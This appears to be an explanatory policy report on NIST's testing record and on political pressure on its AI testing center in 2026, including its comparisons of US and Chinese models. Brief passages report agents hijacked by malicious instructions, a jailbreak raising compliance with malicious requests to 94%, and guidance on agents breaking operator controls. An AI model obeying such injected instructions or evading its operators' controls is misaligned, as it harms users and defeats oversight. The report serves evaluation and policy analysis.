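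*Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), submitted as comments to NIST, argues that foundation models need "fundamentally different approaches" to testing. It contrasts NIST's tradition of certifying systems through measurement with newer evaluations, in which testers attack a model to find unexpected dangerous abilities. A shared task is poorly suited to this search because NIST has to define the task in advance, but it suits many parts of a performance benchmark, such as programming tasks with automatic checks. NIST's 2026 AI Technology Evaluation revives the shared-task method.

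Foundation models also change faster. A face recognition algorithm stays fixed once NIST receives it, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues pointed out that further training can remove a foundation model's safety restrictions after testers have approved it. An annual conference would be too slow to keep up with such changes. The face tests are a better precedent because they accept entries all year and NIST publishes new results roughly every month, but they are easier to run because the task hardly changes.

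Keeping the test data sealed may be the hardest part of NIST's method to copy for foundation models. A face recognition algorithm now has to process a photograph in under two seconds on a single processor core, so NIST can run hundreds of them on its own machines. The largest foundation models need far more computing power, and their developers are reluctant to let copies leave their servers. NIST would often have to send its questions to the developer, as it does in the speaker tests, or negotiate safeguards for each model. Amazon's objection to the face tests would be much more convincing if it came from the developer of such a large model.

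Face recognition tests also differ in having definite answers, since two photographs either show the same person or don't. TREC's judges had more room for disagreement because they had to decide whether a document was relevant. Testing a foundation model can require deciding whether it should tell a parent how much painkiller to give a child, and NIST has no special authority on such questions. It can still measure how often a model refuses and how often it gives a wrong dose, and publish both rates. Grother and colleagues similarly reported both kinds of error for each group and left others to decide how large a gap was acceptable.

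NIST's publication rules carry over best to foundation models because they don't depend on the technology being tested. NIST could require developers to enter under their own names. It could also announce the scoring in advance and publish every result, including those that developers would rather hide. Companies might stay out, as Amazon did, unless their customers insisted on a score.

NIST's face recognition tests earned much of their credibility by publishing every score. The NIST center has not worked this way so far, and its agreements with developers provide for confidential sharing of results. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory built the agency's testing record over decades, and the center cannot claim the same trust for results that outsiders never see.

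## NIST under pressure: the battery additive and cryptography

NIST's tests of search and speech software gave few powerful people a reason to interfere. Two other episodes strained its independence much more. In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce forced out NIST's director after the agency found a battery additive worthless, but protests by scientists got the director reinstated. In 2006 NIST standardized a method of generating random numbers that the NSA could probably predict, and it took seven years to advise people to stop using the method.

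### The battery additive AD-X2

Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling AD-X2 in 1947, claiming that the powder, a mixture of two common salts, could double or triple the life of a car battery. The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, had tested similar additives since the 1920s and warned the public that they didn't work. When the bureau refused to exempt AD-X2 from the warning, Ritchie organized a letter-writing campaign, and by early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about AD-X2, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

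In May 1952 Allen Astin, who ran the bureau, personally supervised a test using a procedure that Ritchie had said was sure to show the powder's merits. Astin later testified that even Ritchie could not tell the treated batteries from the untreated ones. The bureau's scientists thought they knew why the powder still had many satisfied customers. According to Martin (2025), in *Political currents*, Ritchie's instructions had users clean the battery's terminals, top up its fluid and charge it slowly, which could revive a weak battery without any powder. Most customers also had no untreated battery for comparison.

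In February 1953 the Post Office issued a fraud order that barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He got the order suspended. On March 24 his department asked Astin to resign, and Astin did. Weeks complained that the bureau had "not been sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place".

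Scientific societies protested, and nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave with Astin. The bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside experts Congress had set up to oversee it, demanded his return. On April 17 Weeks agreed to keep Astin on while the National Academy of Sciences examined the tests. The Academy's eleven-member committee called them "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). Astin stayed until he retired in 1969.

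### What protected the result

Formal rules did little to protect Astin. Weeks regarded the bureau as his responsibility, and Astin thought he could accomplish nothing without the confidence of his superiors. The Visiting Committee had legal standing but could not overrule the secretary, and the Academy examined the tests only because Weeks asked it to. Weeks backed down on the dismissal because losing 400 staff would have crippled work of military importance and the newspapers had turned against him. The affair produced no new rule to stop a later government from doing the same, and in 2026 the NIST center also lost a director.

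Luck also played a part. Martin reports that the Visiting Committee had doubts about Astin at first and considered using the dispute to install someone its members liked better. Astin's quiet manner and mild politics made him easy to defend. His predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal who had left in 1951 under attack from the House Committee on Un-American Activities. In *Acid Test*, a longer study, Martin (2025) argues that scientists won partly by stressing that they were apolitical, which would have been harder to do on Condon's behalf.

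The Academy's review may not have saved Astin's job either. Martin and APS News both say Weeks made his final decision to keep Astin after the Academy reported that autumn. But Schooley's *Allen V. Astin* dates the announcement to August 21, about two months earlier. If Schooley is right, Weeks had already decided to keep Astin when the review vindicated the tests.

Although the scientists saved Astin's job, they didn't win the argument over the powder. At Senate hearings in June, the committee's chairman, Edward Thye, refused to believe that so many businessmen would keep buying something useless. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical than experience on the road because it allowed a controlled comparison. The committee was not persuaded and declared the question open. The Post Office then dropped the fraud order, leaving Ritchie free to sell AD-X2, and Weeks never conceded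 that the bureau was right.

An AI company with a bad benchmark score could also point to satisfied customers, as Ritchie did, and it would sometimes have a better case. A laboratory can reproduce the one job a car battery has, but a benchmark may leave out something that a model's users value.

AD-X2 was also easy for others to test, since anyone could buy the powder and a few batteries. Outside tests didn't guarantee agreement. Ritchie's supporters promoted an inconclusive test by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as favorable, but the bureau's critics and defenders could at least argue over the same evidence. If a government today disputed the NIST center's score for an unreleased model, no outsider could repeat the test without the developer's help.

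### Dual_EC_DRBG and its two constants

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers. True randomness is slow to collect, so software usually uses a formula to stretch a short random number into a long stream. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG, short for Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, is one such formula. It uses a secret number and two public constants, Q and P. Each round combines the secret number with Q to produce an output, and with P to produce the next secret number.

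A small example with ordinary arithmetic shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Q is 5, P is 10, the secret number is 7, and every result is replaced by its remainder on division by 23. The generator raises 5 to the 7th power and outputs the remainder, 17. It then raises 10 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder, 14, as its next secret number. Outsiders see only the 17. But someone who chose 10 because it is the remainder of 5³ can cube 17 to get 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14. That person now has the new secret number and can calculate every later output. This works because cubing 5⁷ gives the same result as raising 5³ to the 7th power.

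Dual_EC_DRBG does this with points on an elliptic curve, where the hidden relation (the 3 in the example) is far too large to find by trial and error. It also drops 16 bits of each output, so an attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Constants picked to create a trapdoor look exactly the same as constants picked at random, whose relation nobody knows. Cryptographers could therefore prove that a trapdoor was possible, but not that the NSA, which had supplied the constants, knew the relation between them.

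### From adoption to withdrawal

NIST published the algorithm in June 2006 as one of four approved generators, despite having two warnings about it. Members of the industry committee that drafted the original standard knew by 2005 that the constants could hide a trapdoor. In early 2006, other researchers showed that the output was slightly biased. Discarding more of each output would have fixed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

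In a public demonstration in August 2007, the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson made their own pair of constants with a known relation and predicted all the generator's later output from just 32 bytes. After the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the problem in *Wired* that November, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the relation between the official constants, and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

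NIST let users generate their own constants, but a product with the algorithm had to include the official ones to pass NIST's validation program, which federal buyers relied on. More than 50 validated products or components included the algorithm, although many may never have used it.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from its draft guidance in April 2014 and published the final revision of that guidance in June 2015.

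### What the outside reviewers found

NIST asked its standing panel of outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The committee, the modern counterpart of the one that had defended Astin, recruited seven experts, whose separate reports appear in its *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, concluded that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment but instead deferred extensively to NSA". NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time, its staff were busy with the other algorithms, and the Defense Department was already using this one.

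NIST's staff openly admitted that they had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. By that standard the NSA's honesty did not matter, because NIST could have removed the doubt by choosing new constants at random in public.

The experts disagreed about intentions. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Ronald Rivest of MIT was almost certain that the NSA had built a trapdoor, while Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, wrote that there was too little information to tell whether NIST was complicit. The experts had about two months for their review, and many of the original documents were still awaiting legal clearance, some by the NSA. NIST admitted that it deferred to the NSA, so that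 finding is well supported. The finding that it acted in good faith is plausible but rests largely on NIST's own account.

The law required NIST to consult the NSA, whose advice had sometimes been excellent. In the 1970s the NSA changed an earlier government cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, to resist a method of attack that academic researchers discovered only years later. It also pushed to shorten the cipher's key from 64 bits to 56, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. Because the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, it has reasons to strengthen ciphers and reasons to weaken them, and NIST needed its own experts to tell which its advice would do. The NSA has the same conflict of interest in the government's classified AI tests, where it now has the final say.

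In its response, NIST (2015) promised to disclose all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It put another $6 million into its cryptographic work and promised to keep better records. It also created an appeals process, which could consider whether NIST had followed its procedures but not the quality of a standard. The agreement governing its dealings with the NSA was still under review. NIST was still legally required to consult the NSA, and only Congress could change that.

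These reforms depend on keeping enough experts. Rivest had suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. More recently, CyberScoop reported on staff losses in the NIST program that tests encryption products. An official said the program's backlog would be in much better shape without those losses.

The two affairs call for different protections. Weeks attacked a finding that the bureau's scientists understood well, and he did it in public, so other scientists could defend them. The NSA gave advice that NIST lacked the expertise to reject, and much of the exchange stayed private. Job security for NIST's director might have helped Astin, but it would not have stopped Dual_EC_DRBG, because the NSA never had to remove anyone. An AI testing center could also be unable to reject outside advice if it relied on a company's engineers to explain why a test of their model was unfair.

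### The open competitions

NIST had already found a better way to choose an encryption method. In 1997 it began an open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to the Data Encryption Standard. It published the 15 designs it accepted from around the world, and cryptographers spent the next two years looking for weaknesses in each other's work. NIST chose a design by two Belgians in 2000 and issued the standard in 2001. Rivest called AES "perhaps the jewel" of NIST's cryptographic standards. The choice is also modest evidence of neutrality, since an American agency picked a foreign design to protect its own government's data.

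NIST began a later competition in 2016 to replace much of today's encryption, which quantum computers could break if someone builds a large enough one. It chose four algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it published drafts of three standards for comment, and in August 2024 it issued the final versions, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. NIST also invited more designs for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. MeriTalk's *NIST Advances 9 PQC Algorithms for Third Review* reports that public evaluation cut 40 candidates to 14, and then to nine in May 2026.

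In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had successfully attacked HAWK, one of the nine. In a few hours on one server, it worked out keys that could forge signatures for two public challenge problems. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. No product was at risk because HAWK was still a candidate. The open process let the attackers find the weakness before NIST could adopt the design, although HAWK had already passed two rounds of expert review.

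On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the finished 2024 standards. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that an independent panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes NIST had chosen, the attack would take more computing power than the best earlier ones, which were already impractical. A computer can check the proofs of Anthropic's results. But as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, a correct proof doesn't settle what a result means for security, so the panel's work was still necessary.

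On December 3 NIST said it had reviewed the research and remained confident in its new standards. It urged organizations to adopt them faster and promised an earlier schedule for retiring the old methods but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Outsiders have good reason to believe NIST about the new standards because they can read the attack themselves and because the panel separately reached a similar conclusion.

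They can't check the government's position on the old methods in the same way. The day before, the NSA and two other federal offices had disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Sen, *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). The details remain secret, so the public has to take the agencies' word that the threat is not immediate.

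### Could outsiders check a held-out benchmark in the same way?

A good cipher stays secure after its designers publish it, because only the key has to remain secret. Anyone can make their own keys and try to break the cipher, and others can easily confirm a success by checking that the recovered key works. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that attempts by the best AI models to break encryption were the only thing that would make people trust it more. Years of failed attacks by thousands of capable people are strong evidence that a cipher is safe, though not proof.

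A held-out benchmark must stay secret to keep its value, so outsiders can't check it as they can a cipher, which is no weaker for being public. Errors in the benchmark can therefore last a long time, as they did in FrontierMath. Outsiders also can't run an unreleased foundation model, while a student can run AES on a laptop.

Outsiders can still check part of the work, such as the scoring rules and any questions the tester has retired and published. For models already on sale, other researchers can write new questions on the same subject and see whether the models rank in a similar order. A different order would not prove the official test wrong, because the new questions might measure something slightly different, so the result would be much more open to dispute than a successful attack on a cipher.

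The formula and constants of Dual_EC_DRBG were public from the start, but that was not enough without information about how the NSA had chosen the constants. The reviewers raised a similar concern about a set of elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures, which were produced from starting numbers, or seeds, supplied by the NSA. Felten pointed out that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds to find one. He had no evidence that it did, but nobody could rule it out.

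A dishonest tester could do something similar with questions. Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between their scores on 200 random questions has a standard error of 2.7 points. A tester who secretly drew 20 separate sets of questions and used the one that most favored a particular model would give that model a lead of about 5 points on average. Reading the questions afterward would not reveal this, because every question could be sound and every answer correctly marked.

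Felten proposed that NIST generate the constants at random in a public ceremony. A tester could likewise seal a large pool of questions in advance and draw the test from it by public lottery. This would stop anyone from picking a convenient set, but someone would still have to decide how much of the pool to devote to each subject area.

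## Political control of the NIST center in 2026

Between April and November 2026, the NIST center lost two directors. Officials also reportedly told it to delete an announcement, stop publishing its assessments of AI models and report informally to the White House. The Department of Commerce has confirmed the changes of director, but most of the other claims come from reporters' anonymous sources. Information on NIST's website supports some of those sources' claims and complicates the rest.

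### Collin Burns's four days in April

In April the Department of Commerce picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, and replaced him within days. A department spokesman said the next director would be Chris Fall, who led the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Officials have not explained the change on the record. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an unnamed Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. A June Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, instead said the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon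 unrestricted use of its models. According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realizing where Burns had worked.

The accounts also differ on whether Burns had started. Mitchell describes him as still going through onboarding, but according to later reports he was four days into the job. The motive matters more than the timing. A director who has just left a company whose models the center tests does have a conflict of interest, but no official gave that as the reason. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, so there does not seem to be a general rule against hiring from the companies. If the anonymous accounts are right, the White House rejected a director because of which company he came from, and the center would later have to test that company's models.

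### The announcement deleted in May

On May 5 the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the center had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives. The agreements allowed tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies could take part.

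By the following Monday, the page was gone. Its link first showed an error message and later led to the center's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered questions about the removal.

The deletion is therefore certain, but the only explanation comes from the Journal's anonymous sources, who said White House officials had told the center to take the page down while they finished the executive order on AI testing. Their account is plausible because the page described the center as the government's tester of unreleased models for national security, and the order was about to give much of that role to the NSA. As far as anyone has reported, the deletion did not cancel the agreements.

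### What the June instruction stopped

On June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The sources were again anonymous. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work.

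The Journal's sources said the center was still evaluating models for the government, and two people familiar with its work said the same in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July.

The center published two more model assessments that summer. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company. The center completed the assessment on July 8, and NIST released it on July 17. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), has July 8 on its cover but gives the company's market value as of July 17, so someone was still editing it on the day of its release. Routine checks or getting permission from other officials may explain the nine-day gap.

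The second assessment came out on July 23. The center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They updated the results on August 12, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

So a complete ban on model assessments can't have lasted all summer. Officials may have lifted the instruction, exempted Chinese models from it, or approved these two reports individually. The last two explanations are more likely, because NIST's list of AI news in early December included no model assessment after the one of Kimi K3. That list is incomplete, though, and also omits the GLM-5.2 report. No official has published the instruction or said whether it still applies.

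There were also fewer public reports for the instruction to stop than the news coverage suggested. The center had published only a handful of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May. The recent assessments on NIST's early June list of the center's work were of Chinese models. The center's joint tests of unreleased models with Britain dated from when it was the AI Safety Institute. Since then, American models had mostly appeared for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report also compared that model with two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. On the center's private test of moving software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

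The center also kept publishing guidance on how to test models. On October 16 the center, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one practice is to assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps in security. On November 24 the center asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a February 22 deadline for comments. Neither document scores a particular model, so neither conflicts with a halt on model assessments. The Associated Press overstated the case when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

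The center seems to have stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required it to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter to Lutnick in August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that the center's latest evaluations no longer included it. The GLM-5.2 report supports this, since it has sections on capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards but none on censorship. The center may still run such tests privately, or it may have dropped them.

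### Chris Fall's resignation in July

Fall resigned on July 20, three months after taking over. A Commerce spokesman confirmed the resignation to Axios. Another said Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, would also serve as the center's acting director. An unnamed Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates.

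The department's April statement had not described the job as temporary. It said Fall would bring the scientific leadership the country needed to lead the world in evaluating AI. That makes the later explanation a little doubtful, but it doesn't show that anyone forced him out. In his letter, Khanna counted Fall as a second director whom the White House had "abruptly ousted", but Axios and MeriTalk both reported a resignation.

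Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the center still had no permanent director.

### The informal line to the White House

The Associated Press reported on November 8, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and wanted to protect current staff. CNA had reported in October that some of the center's officials would move to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

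The story doesn't name the office or say whether staff only brief it or also need its approval to publish, and these details would matter most for neutrality. A weekly briefing would be ordinary for a government agency, but if the office can hold back a report, the White House controls what the public learns about the models.

The unnamed office may be the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate the government's work on AI. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, none of whom comes from NIST or the Department of Commerce. But no published account connects the force to the center's staff.

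### The administration's reasons

Officials have said little in public to defend any of these steps, so the case for them has to rest partly on the Journal's reporting and partly on the administration's later actions.

Security is the most obvious reason. Models such as Mythos had become good enough at hacking to alarm the Treasury, and Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. From a detailed report on an unreleased model, foreign governments could learn what American companies are about to have, and criminals could learn which model to steal. But the July reports weaken the argument for a general halt, because they gave American models' scores on a test of writing attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. The government evidently thought it safe to publish at least percentage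 scores for how well those models can hack.

Coordination is a better reason for a temporary pause. If the NSA was about to set a secret threshold for dangerous hacking ability, a separate public score from NIST could have confused companies or hinted at where the threshold lay. That reason should have weakened once the White House declared the new testing framework finished in August. Officials also disagreed about the change. Some of the Journal's sources said colleagues resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group the center's existing work. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also described a clash between Cairncross and Bessent, who had been on the same side over the order. The halt may have resulted as much from a struggle over who runs AI policy as from any view about how to test models.

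Defenders of the informal reporting line told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence would help the center. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce imposed export controls on it in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest for influence among cabinet members, advisers and business leaders.

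Britain shows that closeness to a head of government need not ruin a testing body. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, yet Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models and credited the American center with none. Because the British adviser's two jobs are public, outsiders can take them into account when they read the institute's results, which they can't do with an informal arrangement that the White House won't discuss. The White House arrangement also provides no money, which Congress would still have to appropriate.

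### Questions from Congress and other critics

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, was the first member of Congress to object to the reported halt. On June 26 he wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let the center work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published."

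Budd valued the center's reports partly for "highlighting, in a public fashion," how Chinese models compared with American ones. He said its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. This argument supports publishing the reports but doesn't quite support neutrality, because it would be much weaker if the Chinese models came out ahead. Three weeks after his letter, NIST released the GLM-5.2 report, which was the sort of research Budd had in mind, though there is no evidence that the letter influenced it.

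Budd also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers. Others think the passage is about thresholds or decisions on individual models. If Budd is right, the NSA could withhold even harmless results of the classified tests from outside researchers, and the center would have no say.

Democrats followed in August, when a group led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assessed advanced models and limited access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). In a more specific letter on August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted documents and the halt on publication, and to say whether the center would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers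 by September 1. When the Associated Press covered the subject again in November, it mentioned Congress's questions but no reply.

Critics outside Congress worried about what an administration might do with this much control. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that treating model safety as a national security matter encouraged secrecy and crowded out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The national security memorandum that the White House published in June fits his description, because its section on AI threats named security officials but left out the center.

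Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, questioned what role government testing would have when the administration was also encouraging companies to evaluate themselves and hire outside auditors. A center without a clear job is easier to sideline because nobody can name a task it has stopped doing.

### Ideological content and federal purchasing

The center also has some influence over what the government buys. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the center would help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real government work. The two would also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies could adopt.

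At about the same time, GSA published a draft contract clause for AI suppliers. It would let the government test their systems for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content," and any other factors it chose. Trump had already signed an order against what he called "woke" AI in government. FedScoop could not establish whether the center's tests would look for this kind of content. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score models or whether it would publish the results.

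No public evidence shows that the center has run such a test on an American model. But doing so would not be a large change, because the clause and the agreement concern the same purchases and the center already had instructions to test Chinese models for political content.

Testing for political slant can be legitimate, since a government office has good reason to avoid a model that adds political commentary when people ask about their benefits. The hard part is deciding what to count as slant. Suppose an official asks a model to summarize a new rule on housing aid, and the model adds that the rule will leave some families worse off. One grader could mark this as unsolicited ideology and another as a relevant fact. A fair test would use matched requests about rules from both Republican and Democratic administrations and count added comments in either direction. If a test counted only comments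 that annoyed the party in power, a model could pass even if it added comments favoring that party.

A slanted test would do more harm in federal purchasing than in a published ranking. A developer that fails could lose federal business, so it would have a reason to retrain its model to suit the government's preferences, perhaps for its other customers too. If GSA and the center published the questions and grading rules, outsiders could at least see which comments lower a model's score.

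### Control over appointments, publication and scores

The evidence for political control over appointments is strong. Commerce confirmed that it replaced Burns with Fall and put Raman in charge after Fall left, and it can change the center's director without anyone else's consent. Its reasons are disputed. A Secretary of Commerce used the same power against the bureau's director in 1953, but a public revolt by the staff reversed that decision, which didn't happen this time.

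The evidence on publication is good but less complete. Reuters directly observed that the May announcement was gone. The account of the June instruction comes from anonymous sources, but Huston did not deny it when given the chance, and members of both parties took it seriously enough to write to the administration. The two July reports show that the control was not absolute, but no assessment is known to have appeared since, which suggests that the control continued after the summer.

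There is no evidence that anyone changed a score, and the published reports were not written simply to please the administration. The center called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at the time of its release, and found it more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese models of that kind. The center also ranked GLM-5.2 behind the best American models, and Lutnick presented a similar result for Kimi K3 as proof of American leadership.

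Officials who control publication can mislead the public without falsifying any score. Suppose an American and a Chinese model are equally good, and the center compares such pairs many times, with a standard error of 2.7 points on each gap. If officials release only the comparisons that the American model wins, the published gaps will average about 2.2 points in its favor. Checking each report's questions and arithmetic would reveal nothing wrong. Readers would need to know how many comparisons the center had made but not released, and they don't have that information for most of its evaluations.

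An altered score would be easier to catch for some models than for others. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public tests in the center's report. The British institute took part in the evaluation of Kimi K3 and would probably have noticed if the Americans had changed a score. Neither check exists for an unreleased American model that the center tests alone under a confidential agreement.

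## Are the comparisons of American and Chinese models fair?

The center's reports on Chinese models are the most direct evidence of whether it is neutral, because they show which models and tests it chose and how it described the results. Four of them compare Chinese models with American ones in several subjects. The Chinese models are all open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's help.

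### The four assessments

In September 2025 CAISI, as the center was then called, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the gap was largest in hacking and software engineering. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that would derail their work. When the center used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

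In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models, and "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The scores show a larger improvement. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. On SMT 2025, a competition mathematics test, Kimi scored 93.1%, higher than any American model. The two Chinese models tied only on Cybench, another hacking test.

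CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In DeepSeek's own technical report, the model's scores were level with those of American models only two months old.

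In July 2026 CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

### How the center combines benchmarks into one scale

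The two 2026 assessments combine the benchmarks into a single ability score for each model, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The assumed probability that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

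The center sets its rating scale so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 200-point lead therefore multiplies them by √10, or about 3.16. If one model solves a task 50% of the time, its odds are 1, and a model rated 200 points higher has odds of 3.16 and a success rate of 3.16/4.16, or 76%. The same lead adds fewer percentage points on an easy task, raising a 90% success rate to about 97%.

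In the May assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, a gap almost exactly the size of the one in this example. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, which is 51 points below DeepSeek. But the uncertainty in that gap is about 54 points if the errors in the two scores are independent, so the center's data don't show which of the two models is more capable.

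A single scale hides differences between subjects. It predicts that Opus 4.6 is more likely than DeepSeek V4 Pro to solve any given task, yet DeepSeek scored slightly higher on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. The overall gap therefore depends on the weight given to each subject. The center weighted the five subjects equally, so the three mathematics tests together counted as much as the one abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points.

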